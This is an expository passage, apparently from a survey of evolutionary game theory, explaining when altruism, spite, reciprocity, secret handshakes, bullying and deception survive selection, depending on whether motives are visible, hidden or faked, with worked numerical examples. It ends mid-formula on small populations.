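A rare altruist meets selfish residents almost all the time, and in those meetings it earns no more than they do. The residents gain more from their occasional meetings with altruists than altruists gain from each other, so the altruists die out. An agent with a conscience earns 1.5 against the same residents and spreads.

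Altruists can also undermine a trustworthy population. They earn 2, the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't remove them and they may become common by chance. If they grow to more than half the population, a selfish mutant averages more than 2 and can invade.

If nobody can see who has a conscience, trusters have to rely on how common it is. When a share q of trustees is trustworthy, trusting brings 2q on average and refusing brings 1, so trusting is worthwhile only if more than half are trustworthy. But while trust is common, trustees who exploit it get 3 and those with a conscience get only 2, so exploiters spread until trusting is no longer worthwhile. Real signs of character give some information but not perfect information, and the outcome depends on how reliable they are.

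### Altruism that depends on the partner's altruism

Sethi and Somanathan developed a more general account in *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (1999), a working paper that became a journal article in 2001. An agent in their model has an altruism weight α and a second number, λ, which measures how strongly it responds to other people's altruism. As Noeske gives the formula, agent i puts the following weight on agent j's payoff:

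[αᵢ + λ(αⱼ − αᵢ)] / (1 + λ)

Here 0 ≤ α < 1 and λ ≥ 0. If λ is 0, the agent is an ordinary altruist with weight αᵢ. As λ increases, the difference between j's altruism and i's own matters more. For example, an agent with α = 1/2 and λ = 3 puts a weight of 1/8 on someone with the same α, 0.35 on someone with an α of 0.8, and −1/4 on a selfish partner (α = 0). An altruist's weight on a selfish partner is negative whenever λ is greater than 1. Under David Levine's earlier formula, which has αⱼ in place of αⱼ − αᵢ, that weight is never negative.

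In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions, as when many boats fish the same lake. Sethi and Somanathan prove that in a class of these games, reciprocators can invade a selfish population. These reciprocators put a negative weight on selfish agents' payoffs and a positive weight on those of sufficiently altruistic agents. The journal version of *Preference evolution and reciprocity* establishes this both when players meet at random and when similar types tend to meet.

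The fishing version of the running example, with k = −1/2, shows how this can happen. The table compares the reciprocator just described with an altruist and a spiteful agent, each of whom gives everyone the same weight.

| Type | Earns with a selfish partner | Selfish partner earns | Earns with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Altruist (always 1/8) | 15.92 | 16.27 | 16.18 |
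| Spiteful (always −1/4) | 16.07 | 15.48 | 15.51 |
| Reciprocator (−1/4 or 1/8) | 16.07 | 15.48 | 16.18 |

When agents place a fixed weight on their partners' payoffs, altruism again fails in this game, and spite spreads and leaves everyone worse off. A reciprocator acts spitefully towards selfish partners and altruistically towards other reciprocators, so it can invade and still do well once it is common.

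A reciprocator and a selfish partner together earn 31.55, less than the 32 that two selfish agents earn, while two reciprocators earn 32.36. Sethi and Somanathan find the same pattern in their more general setting: reciprocal preferences reduce efficiency when they are rare and increase it when they are widespread. They argue that reciprocity should therefore depend less than plain altruism or envy on the details of how selection works.

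Whether the reciprocator can invade also depends on the game. In the complements version, the same reciprocator earns 43.91 with a selfish partner, less than the residents' 44.44, because its hostility leads the partner to put in less effort. If α stayed at 1/2 but λ were below 1, it would give selfish partners a small positive weight and could invade in this version too.

Sethi and Somanathan also conjectured that fewer reciprocal preferences would survive competition with one another, and this holds in the fishing game. A mutant with α = 1/2 and λ = 7 that appears among the reciprocators gives them a weight of only 1/16. They still give it 1/8, because they respond to its α, which is the same as theirs. The mutant earns 16.23 with them, compared with their 16.18. Further mutations of this kind would bring the weight that reciprocators give each other down towards zero, and their fitness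 back towards 16. Noeske studied a related model in which each agent's underlying altruism or spite is fixed and only the strength of reciprocity evolves. The overall weight that agents put on each other becomes positive when their actions are complements and negative when they are substitutes, as it does when the weight itself evolves.

### The cost of finding out

In the trust game, even selfish people are willing to deal with someone who has a conscience. Harris's prisoner's dilemma is less favourable to reciprocators, because both players choose at the same time and a selfish partner always defects. A reciprocator that recognizes selfish partners can avoid being exploited, but it gains only when it meets another reciprocator. With b = 3 and perfectly visible motives, a reciprocator's average payoff is twice the reciprocators' share of the population, while a selfish agent's is zero, so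 reciprocators always do better, but only slightly when they are rare.

Harris asks what happens if agents can give up some fitness to improve their chances of learning a partner's type. In a simplified version, suppose that checking lowers fitness by 0.02, that it is the only way to find out, and that six agents in a thousand are reciprocators. The benefit of checking to a reciprocator's fitness then averages 0.012, which is less than the 0.02 lost. But reciprocators value mutual cooperation for its own sake. If they value it at 5 instead of the 2 it adds to fitness, checking appears to be worth 0.03, so they check and end up with lower average fitness than selfish agents, who don't.

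Harris shows that this can prevent reciprocity from spreading from a small initial share, however easy the information is to acquire, when cooperation brings only a modest benefit or the preference for it is intense. If the benefit is large, easily acquired information helps reciprocators. If the benefit is modest, they can spread further when information is hard to acquire, because they then delay acquiring it until they are common enough to have a larger advantage.

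## Cooperation among a rare type, and the advantage of bullies

In Harris's prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators benefit only when they meet each other. Robson had shown in 1990 that a rare type may need no other advantage. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, he introduced a mutant that carries a costless signal and looks for the same signal in its opponents. If an opponent lacks the signal, the mutant acts as the residents do and gets the same payoff they would. If the opponent has it, the two mutants act in a way that gives both a higher payoff. Robson called this a secret handshake.

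Robson's mutants inherit the whole routine, but a suitable preference can produce the same behaviour. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent's fitness is as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Selfish agents defect whatever their partner does, so selfish residents earn 1 each. The mutant shares their utility except that it values mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2. It therefore prefers to defect if its partner defects, for 1 rather than 0, and to cooperate if its partner cooperates, for 7 rather than 4. When motives are visible, the mutant defects against selfish residents but can cooperate with other mutants.

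If mutants make up a share ε of the population, they earn (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε on average, while residents earn 1. (Alger and Weibull print 2 − ε, which would be right if mutants made up 1 − ε of the population.) Two mutants can also both defect in equilibrium, in which case they earn the same as residents. In a third equilibrium, each cooperates a quarter of the time and earns about 1.44 when they meet. But selfish preferences count as unstable if rare mutants do better than residents in at least one equilibrium.

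With one mutant in every hundred individuals, mutants average 1.01. Their lead grows as they spread and meet each other more often. However, as with Harris's reciprocators, the fitness lost in recognizing partners can outweigh a small initial lead. Some theorists also doubt that anything as complex as a handshake would evolve.

### Whether the cooperation lasts

Robson found that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the handshake achieves the better outcome only temporarily. Once everyone carries the signal and cooperates, a new mutant that carries the signal but defects earns 4 while everyone else earns 2.

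The better outcome is more secure in a coordination game. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Choosing B is evolutionarily stable against mutants with any other fixed action, so a population can get stuck with it. Mutants with a handshake choose B with residents and A with each other, and they take over. A later mutant that gives the signal and then chooses B earns nothing against them, so it can't exploit them. Robson's argument applies to any game with several evolutionarily stable strategies that have different payoffs, and it undermines all but those with the highest payoff. He also suggested that it makes cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

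If partners can see each other's preferences, and not just a signal, an agent that is certain to defect can't pass for a cooperator. But an agent that values mutual cooperation at 7 is still easy to exploit. When it meets a mutant that is visibly committed to cooperating half the time, it expects a utility of 3.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it cooperates. The mutant then earns 3 on average, while the agents it exploits earn 2 from each other and 1 from the mutant.

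An agent that values mutual cooperation at 4 is more careful. If its partner is certain to cooperate, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it is willing to cooperate. If there is any chance that the partner will defect, it strictly prefers to defect. A mutant that sometimes defects therefore earns at most 1 from such residents, and one that always cooperates earns at most 2. Mutants that treat each other alike also cannot earn more than 2 each from one another. A population of these agents can thus sustain cooperation, even though each of them could earn 4 by defecting.

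### Why a stable outcome must be efficient

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) generalized the handshake argument in *Evolution of Preferences*. They studied symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions and allowed mutants to have any preferences over the outcomes. They call a strategy efficient if no other strategy would give two players higher fitness when both used it. They proved that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient.

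The proof relies on there being, for any inefficient outcome, a mutant that can exploit it. One such mutant is indifferent between all outcomes. Every action is a best choice for it, so in equilibrium it can copy the residents when it meets one of them and use the efficient strategy when it meets its own kind. It then does as well with residents as they do with each other, and better with its own kind.

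This also applies to the altruists who took over the complements game. Mutants that match the altruists' effort of 7.5 but choose 10 with each other can invade, because they earn 50 when they meet each other instead of 46.88.

Dekel and colleagues also show that an outcome is stable if the strategy is efficient and is a strict equilibrium, which means that anyone who departed from it alone would lose fitness. If the residents are committed to such a strategy, a mutant that does anything else with them earns less than they do, because the equilibrium is strict. A mutant that copies the residents when it meets them and behaves differently only with other mutants can't gain either, because the strategy is efficient. In the coordination game, choosing A meets both requirements, while choosing B is a strict equilibrium but isn't efficient.

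Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is efficient but isn't an equilibrium in terms of fitness, so this condition doesn't cover it. Alger and Weibull still list it as stable, and the example of the wary cooperators shows how it can be stable.

The theorem is about behaviour and doesn't identify a winning preference. In the coordination game, residents who all choose A might be selfish, altruistic or attached to A, and mutants who behave as they do can persist among them indefinitely. Dekel and colleagues call a population stable if all the resident types earn the same and a few mutants can neither outperform them nor change their behaviour much. They also found that when preferences are hidden, stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria but need not be efficient.

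Another limit is that preferences in their model depend only on what the two parties do. Reciprocators also care about the other party's type, and such preferences can protect an inefficient outcome. Suppose that residents of the coordination game choose B with each other. When they meet an outsider, they stop caring about their own payoff and choose A a third of the time. An outsider then earns 2/3 from a resident whichever action it takes, while residents earn 1 from each other. Mutants with a handshake still earn 2 from each other, but while they are rare they meet too seldom to make up for the loss.

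Earlier work had also cast doubt on the link between recognition and efficiency. In *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, Banerjee and Weibull (1993) built a general model in which players respond to some observable characteristic of their opponents. In earlier examples, such responses had led selection away from Nash equilibrium or destabilized inefficient equilibria, but Banerjee and Weibull found that these results were not robust. In their model, an inefficient equilibrium can be weakly stable and an efficient one can be unstable. The efficiency theorem therefore requires, in addition to recognition, that mutants with the right preferences arise and that their partners respond to those preferences as the theory assumes.

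### Agents that never back down

Handshake mutants leave the residents' behaviour unchanged. Other mutants succeed by changing it, as spiteful agents do in the fishing game. The hawk-dove game is a two-action version of this. Two individuals compete for a resource, and each can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). An agent's fitness is as follows.

| | Partner plays hawk | Partner plays dove |
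|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Agent plays dove | 0 | 2 |

A selfish agent wants to play hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk. If two selfish agents behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to play hawk with probability 2/3. Each action then gives an expected fitness of 2/3.

Suppose a mutant appears that always prefers to play hawk, and everyone can see this. Its selfish partner would earn −1 by fighting and 0 by giving way, so the partner gives way and the mutant earns 4. While such mutants are rare, they earn about six times as much as the selfish residents.

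Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, generalized this example. They considered populations in which everyone is either selfish or committed to a particular action, and showed that an all-selfish population is unstable if the game has at least one bully strategy. Alger and Weibull call a strategy a bully if it earns more against each of its best replies than those replies earn against it. Hawk is a bully strategy because the best reply to it is dove, and the hawk then earns 4 while the dove earns 0. The prisoner's dilemma has no bully strategy, because the best reply to defection is defection, which gives both parties 1, and cooperation earns less than its best reply.

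Hawks don't take over completely, because when two hawks meet, each earns −1. If hawks make up a share μ of the population, they average 4(1 − μ) − μ. Selfish agents earn nothing from hawks and 2/3 from each other, so they average (2/3)(1 − μ). The table shows what happens as hawks spread.

| Share of hawks | Hawks earn | Selfish agents earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
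| 10% | 3.50 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 31% (4/13) | 2.46 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 77% (10/13) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% | −0.50 | 0.07 | −0.44 |

Hawks and selfish agents earn the same, 2/13, when hawks are 10/13 of the population. Below that share hawks do better and become more common, and above it selfish agents do better. Agents committed to dove can't invade this mixture, because both types play hawk against them and they earn nothing.

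The first hawks raise the population's average fitness. Two selfish agents earn only 4/3 between them on average because they sometimes fight, whereas a hawk and a partner who gives way earn 4. Average fitness is highest when 4/13 of the population are hawks, but hawks at that point still earn over five times as much as selfish agents, so they keep spreading. When they stop spreading, both types earn less than a quarter of what everyone earned in the all-selfish population.

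Overall behaviour in this mixture is more aggressive than in the all-selfish equilibrium, although Alger and Weibull describe it as the same. Individuals play hawk about 80 per cent of the time instead of 67, and both parties fight in about 62 per cent of meetings instead of 44. The all-selfish equilibrium is also inefficient, because two selfish agents earn only 2/3 each, while two doves earn 2 each. The all-selfish population was therefore already vulnerable to a handshake by mutants that play dove with each other. Alger and Weibull mistakenly call the equilibrium efficient and use its collapse to argue that efficiency isn't enough for stability.

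The mixture of hawks and selfish agents is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a mutant plays hawk against every resident but dove with its own kind. Selfish agents give way to it as they would to any hawk, and it earns 2 against other mutants, whereas a hawk earns −1 against other hawks. Alger and Weibull conclude that selection may favour a fixed mixture of rational and aggressive individuals. This is right if the only types are hawks, doves and selfish agents, as in the example, but such an inefficient mixture can't survive if every preference over outcomes is possible.

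Hawks succeed because selfish agents care only about their own fitness, and so give way and get 0 rather than play hawk and get −1. If residents instead played dove only against opponents who are certain to play dove, and hawk against anyone else, a committed hawk would get −1 from nearly every meeting. Playing hawk against a hawk lowers the residents' own fitness too, but like the resentful responders in the bargaining game, they rarely have to do it if everyone can see that they would. A population of such agents can sustain mutual dove play, which gives each agent a fitness of 2.

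### Acting as if one had moved first

A visible commitment lets an agent do as well as if it had moved first, even though both parties choose at the same time. A selfish partner who knows what the agent will do chooses its best response. The agent therefore does best by committing to the action a first mover would choose in anticipation of that response, which is hawk in the hawk-dove game.

The running example has a first-mover action too. In the complements game, a selfish partner who sees an effort of x chooses 5 + x/4. An agent that commits to x therefore has a fitness of 12.5x − 0.875x², which is highest at an effort of 7.14. It then earns 44.64, compared with 44.44 for each of two selfish agents. An agent with an altruism weight of about 0.26 chooses the same effort when its partner is selfish, which is why agents with that weight earned the most among selfish residents. In the substitutes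 game, the best commitment is 4.29, which earns 16.07 instead of 16. The partner's response determines which effort is best, and any visible motive that leads to that effort brings the same fitness.

When motives are visible, a selfish population can resist committed mutants only in games where moving first earns no more than the residents already earn. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, because a selfish partner defects whatever the first mover does. Commitment to a single action therefore gains nothing, and only a handshake can succeed. In the coordination game, both methods work, but commitment works much faster. If residents are stuck at B, a mutant visibly committed to A leads its selfish partner to choose A too, so it earns 2 in nearly every meeting, while a handshake mutant earns 2 only when it meets its own kind.

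An agent with a fixed action also cannot respond to others, and this can stop it from taking over the population even when it isn't a bully. In the complements game, two agents committed to 7.14 earn 45.92 each, but a selfish agent earns 46.05 by responding to one of them. If these were the only two types, both would survive, with committed agents making up about 61 per cent of the population.

Larger groups don't necessarily protect selfish agents. In the working paper *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied groups whose members know each other's preferences. They found that a selfish population may fail to resist agents whose preferences seem realistic and depend on other people's payoffs as well as their own. If the groups are large enough, selfishness may be unstable from any starting mix of types.

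### When the parties come from different populations

Buyers and sellers, or males and females, belong to separate populations with different actions and interests. A mutant male looking for a mate never meets another mutant male, so a handshake works only if suitable mutants are present in both populations at once. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the model of Dekel and colleagues to such cases, with one individual from each population in every meeting.

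They use Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes as an example. Males can be faithful or philandering, and females can be coy (insist on a long courtship) or fast. The first number in each cell is the male's fitness and the second is the female's.

| | Coy | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

Selfish agents have only one Nash equilibrium, in which males are faithful with probability 5/8 and females are coy with probability 5/6. Males then earn 2.5 and females 1.25. No pair of fixed strategies is evolutionarily stable.

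Tu and Juang show that with visible preferences, all males can be faithful and all females fast, with everyone earning 5. In their example, males want to be faithful if there is any chance the female will be coy, and are indifferent if she is certain to be fast. Females want to be coy if there is any chance the male will philander, and are indifferent if he is certain to be faithful. Like the wary cooperators, these females are willing to leave themselves open to exploitation only when their partner is certain not to exploit them.

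Whether mutants can upset this outcome depends on how their fitness is compared with the residents'. Tu and Juang adapt a criterion that Cressman proposed in 1992, under which an invasion fails if the mutants in at least one population do worse than the residents there. They reason that mutants who profit only at the expense of other mutants lose this advantage when their victims die out. An older criterion, which Taylor proposed in 1979, adds up fitness across all the populations. When individuals inherit fixed strategies and meet only members of other populations, the stable outcomes under both criteria are the strict Nash equilibria. When individuals inherit visible preferences, Taylor's criterion is harder to meet.

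Taylor's and Cressman's criteria give different results if philandering with a fast female brings a male 16 instead of 15. Mutants in both populations behave like residents except when they meet each other. Then the male philanders and the female is fast. Their fitness in these meetings adds up to 11, while a resident pair's adds up to 10, so the mutants succeed under Taylor's criterion. They fail under Cressman's, because female mutants get −5 from meeting male mutants and die out, which leaves male mutants with nobody to exploit. Taylor's sum makes more sense when the same individuals take both roles at different times, because a lineage can then make up in one role for what it loses in the other.

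Tu and Juang prove that when there are several populations, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Many outcomes can meet this condition, including very unequal ones. With two populations, a Pareto-efficient outcome is stable if it is also a strict equilibrium. When mutants from the two populations meet, one side can then gain only if the other loses, and the losing side has no other meetings in which to recover its loss.

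Suppose there are three populations and mutants make up the same small share ε of each. When two mutants and a resident meet, one mutant gains 3 and the other loses 1. Mutants from the first population gain when they meet mutants from the second, mutants from the second gain from the third, and mutants from the third gain from the first. One mutant loses in each of these meetings, but each type of mutant gains about 2ε on average. For three or more populations, Tu and Juang therefore use a stronger sufficient condition for stability, which is that whenever any subgroup of the players changes its behaviour, the total fitness of that subgroup falls.

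## What happens when motives are hidden or faked

Handshakes, bullying and the altruism that spreads in the complements game all depend on agents recognizing what their partners want. If motives are private, an agent knows only its own motive and how common each motive is in the population. It has to choose the same effort with every partner, based on the average effort it expects from them.

In the complements game (m = 10, k = 1/2), residents with the stable altruism weight of 1/3 choose an effort of 7.5 and earn 46.88. A selfish mutant earns only 46.49 if its partner can see that it is selfish, because the partner cuts its effort to 7.27. If the partner can't see this, it still chooses 7.5, and the mutant earns 47.27 by choosing its best reply, 6.88.

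Hidden selfish agents therefore spread, and they keep their advantage as they become more common. When half the population is selfish, average effort ȳ is 7.06, selfish agents earn 45.76 and altruists earn 45.42. Both types face the same average effort, but only selfish agents choose the best reply to it. An agent with weight α deviates from the best reply by αkȳ/2, which lowers its payoff by the square of that amount. Once no altruists remain, everyone earns 44.44, so the population's fitness has fallen even though selfish agents were fitter than altruists throughout.

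Because the loss is a square, it doesn't depend on the sign of α, so hidden spite disappears too. In the fishing game (k = −1/2), spiteful residents with a weight of −0.2 earn 15.63. A selfish mutant earns 15.58 if they can see its motive and 15.67 if they can't. Selfish agents take over here too, but fitness rises from 15.63 to 16. Hiding motives lowers a population's fitness when visible motives would have produced altruism and raises it when they would have produced spite.

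### The general result and its assumptions

Alger and Weibull prove that if preferences are private, meetings are random and the population is infinitely large, selfish preferences are stable against every type that behaves differently, and all those types are unstable. Their result covers any continuous utility function, not just altruism and spite, and groups of any size. When mutants are rare, nearly everyone meets only residents. Selfish residents already choose the best reply to what other residents do, so a mutant that does something else earns less. If residents are not choosing the best reply, a mutant that chooses it earns more.

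A rare mutant can still have a large effect on behaviour. Alger gives a version of the stag hunt in which a hunter can hunt the stag, hunt the hare, or hunt the stag only after seeing a snake on the path, which happens a quarter of the time. The residents enjoy killing stags so much that they don't mind which animal they hunt if their partner hunts the stag exactly a quarter of the time, so they can all follow the snake rule. But if even a few mutants always hunt hares, the chance of meeting a stag hunter drops below a quarter, and the residents abandon the rule. The theorem still holds because, with continuous payoffs, whatever selfish residents switch to is close to something they could have been doing before the mutants arrived.

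Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a related conclusion in 2001. According to Gamba, they allowed every possible preference and showed that if preferences are unobservable, any outcome supported by a stable mix of preferences must be a Nash equilibrium when payoffs are measured in fitness. Like the efficiency theorem for visible preferences, this result is about behaviour and doesn't identify a winning preference.

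Dekel and colleagues add that, with hidden preferences, every strict equilibrium is stable, including inefficient ones. In the coordination game, a population in which everyone chooses B therefore continues to do so, even though each member earns 1 and would earn 2 if everyone chose A. Selfish partners can't see a mutant's commitment to A, so they keep choosing B, and the mutant earns nothing in almost every meeting.

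All these results assume that people have correct beliefs about how others behave on average. Gamba shows that if they don't, altruism can survive even when it is hidden. In her example, player 1 can stop immediately, which gives her 1 and player 2 nothing. If she continues, player 2 can stop and take 2, leaving her with nothing. If he also continues, player 1 either takes 3 and leaves him 1, or takes 2 and leaves him 4. Everyone is equally likely to play either role. Altruists, who want the largest total payoff, always continue. Selfish people expect others not to cooperate, so they stop as soon as they can.

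Stopping also prevents selfish people from finding out that they are wrong, because a selfish player 1 never learns what player 2 would have done, and a selfish player 2 never learns how player 1 would have ended the game. If a share q of the population is altruistic, altruists average 3q and selfish people 0.5 + q, so altruists do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population. With correct beliefs, a selfish person among altruists would continue in both roles and average 3.5, while altruists average 3. Altruism is therefore protected only as long as selfish people neither experiment nor hear about other people's games.

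### Motives that are sometimes visible

Most real cases lie between full visibility and none. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), Heifetz and colleagues considered one such case, in which partners know each other's preferences in a fixed share of matches and know nothing about them in the rest.

The running example can illustrate what this does to altruism. Let p be the share of visible matches, and consider a mutant that is slightly more altruistic than residents with weight α. In a hidden match its partner doesn't respond, so each extra unit of effort lowers the mutant's own fitness by αky. In a visible match the partner adds r units for each extra unit from the mutant, where r = k(1 + α)/2 is the slope of the residents' reaction line, and the mutant's net gain per unit is (r − α)ky. The mutant also raises its effort more in a visible match, by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), because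 each party's increase prompts a further increase by the other. Gains and losses balance when

p(r − α)/(1 − r²) = (1 − p)α

The table gives the solutions for the complements game.

| Share of matches that are visible | Stable altruism weight | Effort | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.67 | 44.44 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 6.73 | 44.65 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 7.02 | 45.55 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 7.39 | 46.60 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 7.50 | 46.88 |

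The stable weight shrinks toward zero roughly in proportion as visibility falls. Some altruism persists at any visibility above zero, because even an occasional response from a partner can make up for the loss from a very small amount of altruism. The same holds for spite. If half the matches in the fishing game are visible, the stable weight is −0.11 instead of −0.2.

Dekel and colleagues study games with only a few actions. They assume that each agent sees its partner's preferences with probability p, whether or not the partner sees its own. For outcomes in which everyone takes a single action for certain, their results for full visibility still hold when p is almost 1, and their results for hidden preferences mostly hold when p is almost 0. The exception is that any p above zero can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable.

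Harris's prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone defects and earns nothing, and that mutants appear who cooperate only when they recognize another mutant, which they do with probability p. Against residents, mutants defect and earn nothing, as residents do. When two mutants meet and both recognize each other, each earns 2. If only one recognizes the other, it loses 1 and the other gains 3, so mutants still gain 1 on average. Across all their meetings with each other, mutants average 2p, which is more than residents earn for any p above zero.

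In the coordination game, one-sided recognition is more damaging because it leaves both players with nothing. The same kind of mutant can invade a B-playing population only if each mutant recognizes the other more than two thirds of the time.

### Noisy signs of character and costly scrutiny

Frank's argument for an evolved conscience works even when people cannot see each other's motives perfectly. In his 1987 model, signs of honesty are informative but unreliable, and learning more about a partner takes effort. Both features allow honest and dishonest people to coexist.

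The trust game from the discussion of reciprocity shows why. The trustee earns 1 if not trusted, 2 for rewarding trust and 3 for exploiting it, and trusting is worthwhile if the trustee is more likely than not to be honest. Suppose that 80 per cent of honest people look honest and 80 per cent of dishonest people look dishonest.

If between 20 and 80 per cent of trustees are honest, trusters do best by trusting only those who look honest. Honest trustees then average 1.8, because the fifth of them who look dishonest are not trusted. Dishonest trustees average 1.4, because a fifth of them pass as honest and earn 3, so honesty spreads. Once more than 80 per cent of trustees are honest, even one who looks dishonest is probably honest, so trusters trust everyone. Dishonest trustees then earn 3 every time and honest ones earn 2, which brings the honest share back to 80 per cent.

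This works only if the signs are right at least two thirds of the time. Below that, dishonest people gain more from passing as honest than they lose from being found out, and honesty declines until nobody trusts anyone. And if fewer than 20 per cent of people are honest to begin with, looking honest isn't enough to earn trust, so a conscience brings no advantage.

Scrutiny leads to a similar balance. Suppose that appearances reveal nothing, but a truster can give up 0.1 to find out for certain whether a trustee is honest. If more than 90 per cent of trustees are honest, trusters stop checking because it loses them more than it saves, and dishonest trustees prosper. If slightly fewer than 90 per cent are honest, every truster checks, and dishonest trustees earn 1 while honest ones earn 2. The population settles with 90 per cent of trustees honest and half of the trusters checking, where both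 kinds of trustee earn 2. Honest people can't take over completely, because they are protected by checking, which stops when dishonest people become too rare.

Unlike Harris's reciprocators, trusters here check only when doing so is worth at least as much as it costs in fitness.

### Mimics

In these examples the quality of the signs is fixed. Larry Samuelson objected to this in 2001 because, if looking cooperative brings benefits, selection should favour mimics who look cooperative and then defect. Gamba quotes his conclusion that the indirect evolutionary approach can meet this challenge only if observability is itself "endogenously determined within the model".

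In the complements game, a selfish agent that passes for an altruist earns 0.39 more than altruists earn from each other. Selection would therefore favour a disguise that lowered the agent's payoff by less than 0.39. As disguises improved, agents would gain less from responding to appearances.

Defenders of the approach reply that some signs, such as blushing or uncontrollable anger, are hard to fake. Robson and Samuelson (2011), quoted in Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), answer that such signs and their link to emotion also evolved, and that mimicry is common among animals. They consider the approach incomplete until a single model covers the evolution of preferences, of signals about preferences, and of reactions to those signals.

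Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. A type in their model consists of a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, numbered from 1 upwards. Level 1 doesn't reduce fitness, but each higher level reduces it more, without limit. The reduction could come from the energy that a larger brain uses, or from the practical skills that people fail to learn while they practise deception.

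When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim expect any action, even one that no one in the population has ever taken. The victim then chooses its best reply to this false expectation. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium. Heller and Mohlin chose this extreme form of deception to keep the model tractable and to give deceivers as much scope as possible to exploit others.

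### When honesty survives deception

Even so, in most games deception doesn't make inefficient behaviour stable. Heller and Mohlin call a pair of actions efficient if it gives the two players the highest total fitness. They prove that in a stable population, the most sophisticated agents must behave efficiently with each other. Otherwise, equally sophisticated mutants could behave as these agents do towards everyone else, but recognise each other by a secret handshake and do better among themselves.

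Their main theorem extends this to all types and all meetings, in games where no two outcomes give the same payoff or the same total. If two types behave efficiently with their own kind but not with each other, a mixture of them is unstable. When one type becomes slightly more common, its members meet their own kind more often and do better, so it keeps growing.

If everyone takes the same efficient action, sophistication has a fitness cost and no benefit, so selection removes it. A stable population in these games can therefore contain only naive agents. Whether such a population can resist a deceiver depends on what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. They divide the cost of each level of sophistication above the first by the probability that an agent at that level deceives a naive agent, and the effective cost is the smallest of these ratios. In some games agents can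 punish, meaning that they have an action that keeps the other party below the efficient payoff whatever that party does. In these games, the efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from unilaterally departing from it is no greater than the effective cost.

In Harris's prisoner's dilemma, an agent who defects on a cooperator earns 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. Suppose that only one level of deception matters and that it costs 0.3. If it succeeds half the time, its effective cost (the cost divided by the success rate) is 0.6, which is less than the gain. A deceiver can then earn 2.2 on average (2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3), and cooperation isn't stable. If deception succeeds only a fifth of the time, its effective cost is 1.5 and a deceiver earns at most 1.9 on average. Cooperation is then stable among naive agents who defect on anyone they can see isn't committed to cooperating.

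If the ability to deceive carries too small a fitness penalty, these games have no stable population when the efficient outcome isn't an equilibrium. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle, but leave the proof to future work. Naive cooperators would attract deceivers, individuals with several levels of sophistication would coexist for a time and behave inefficiently, and eventually naive cooperators would return. However small the penalty, deceivers don't threaten efficient outcomes that are also equilibria, such as choosing A in the coordination game, because they gain nothing by departing from them.

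Games of pure conflict are different because the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a stable population can contain both deceivers and victims. Suppose that sophistication at level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and lets it always deceive level 1, while level 3 lowers the payoff by more than 2. If a tenth of the population is at level 1 and the rest at level 2, agents at level 1 lose to the other nine tenths and average −0.9. Agents at level 2 win a tenth of their games, draw on average with each other and lose 1 for their sophistication, so they also average −0.9, whereas everyone would average 0 if the whole population were at level 1.

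The model answers Samuelson in part by showing that cooperation can survive mimics, but it still assumes perfect visibility whenever deception fails or both agents are equally sophisticated. Heller and Mohlin relax this assumption by supposing that, in matches without deception, each agent sees the other's preferences only with probability p. A slightly weaker efficiency requirement still holds for any p above zero, at least for the most sophisticated agents. But cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable for every p below 1, even if deception would never be worthwhile. Since a handshake can also destabilize mutual defection, the game has no stable outcome when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

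Their model also covers only preferences over actions. If agents can also care about their partner's type, as reciprocators do, inefficient behaviour can again be stable, to an extent that depends on the fitness burden of deception. When the burden of an extra level of deception is small enough, a population that always takes a single action can be stable only if that action is a Nash equilibrium in terms of fitness.

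### Small populations

The argument for selfishness under hidden motives also holds only in a large population. In a small one, a mutant can gain a relative advantage by making others worse off, even if this lowers its own fitness. Mark Schaffer made this point in 1988 about inherited actions rather than inherited motives.

Suppose twelve agents play the complements game in pairs, with hidden motives. Eleven choose the selfish effort of 6.67 whoever they meet, and a mutant chooses 6.47. The mutant's lower effort reduces its own fitness by 0.04, to 44.41, and its partner's by 0.65. The partner's loss lowers the average fitness of the eleven residents by 0.06, to 44.39, so the mutant is fitter than the average resident.

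In a population of N agents, a lone mutant beats the residents if its own fitness exceeds their average. Its partner makes up one of the N − 1 residents, so harming the partner by one unit helps the mutant's relative position as much as gaining 1/(N − 1) for itself. The stable action is therefore the one that an agent with an altruism weight of

α = −1/(N − 1)

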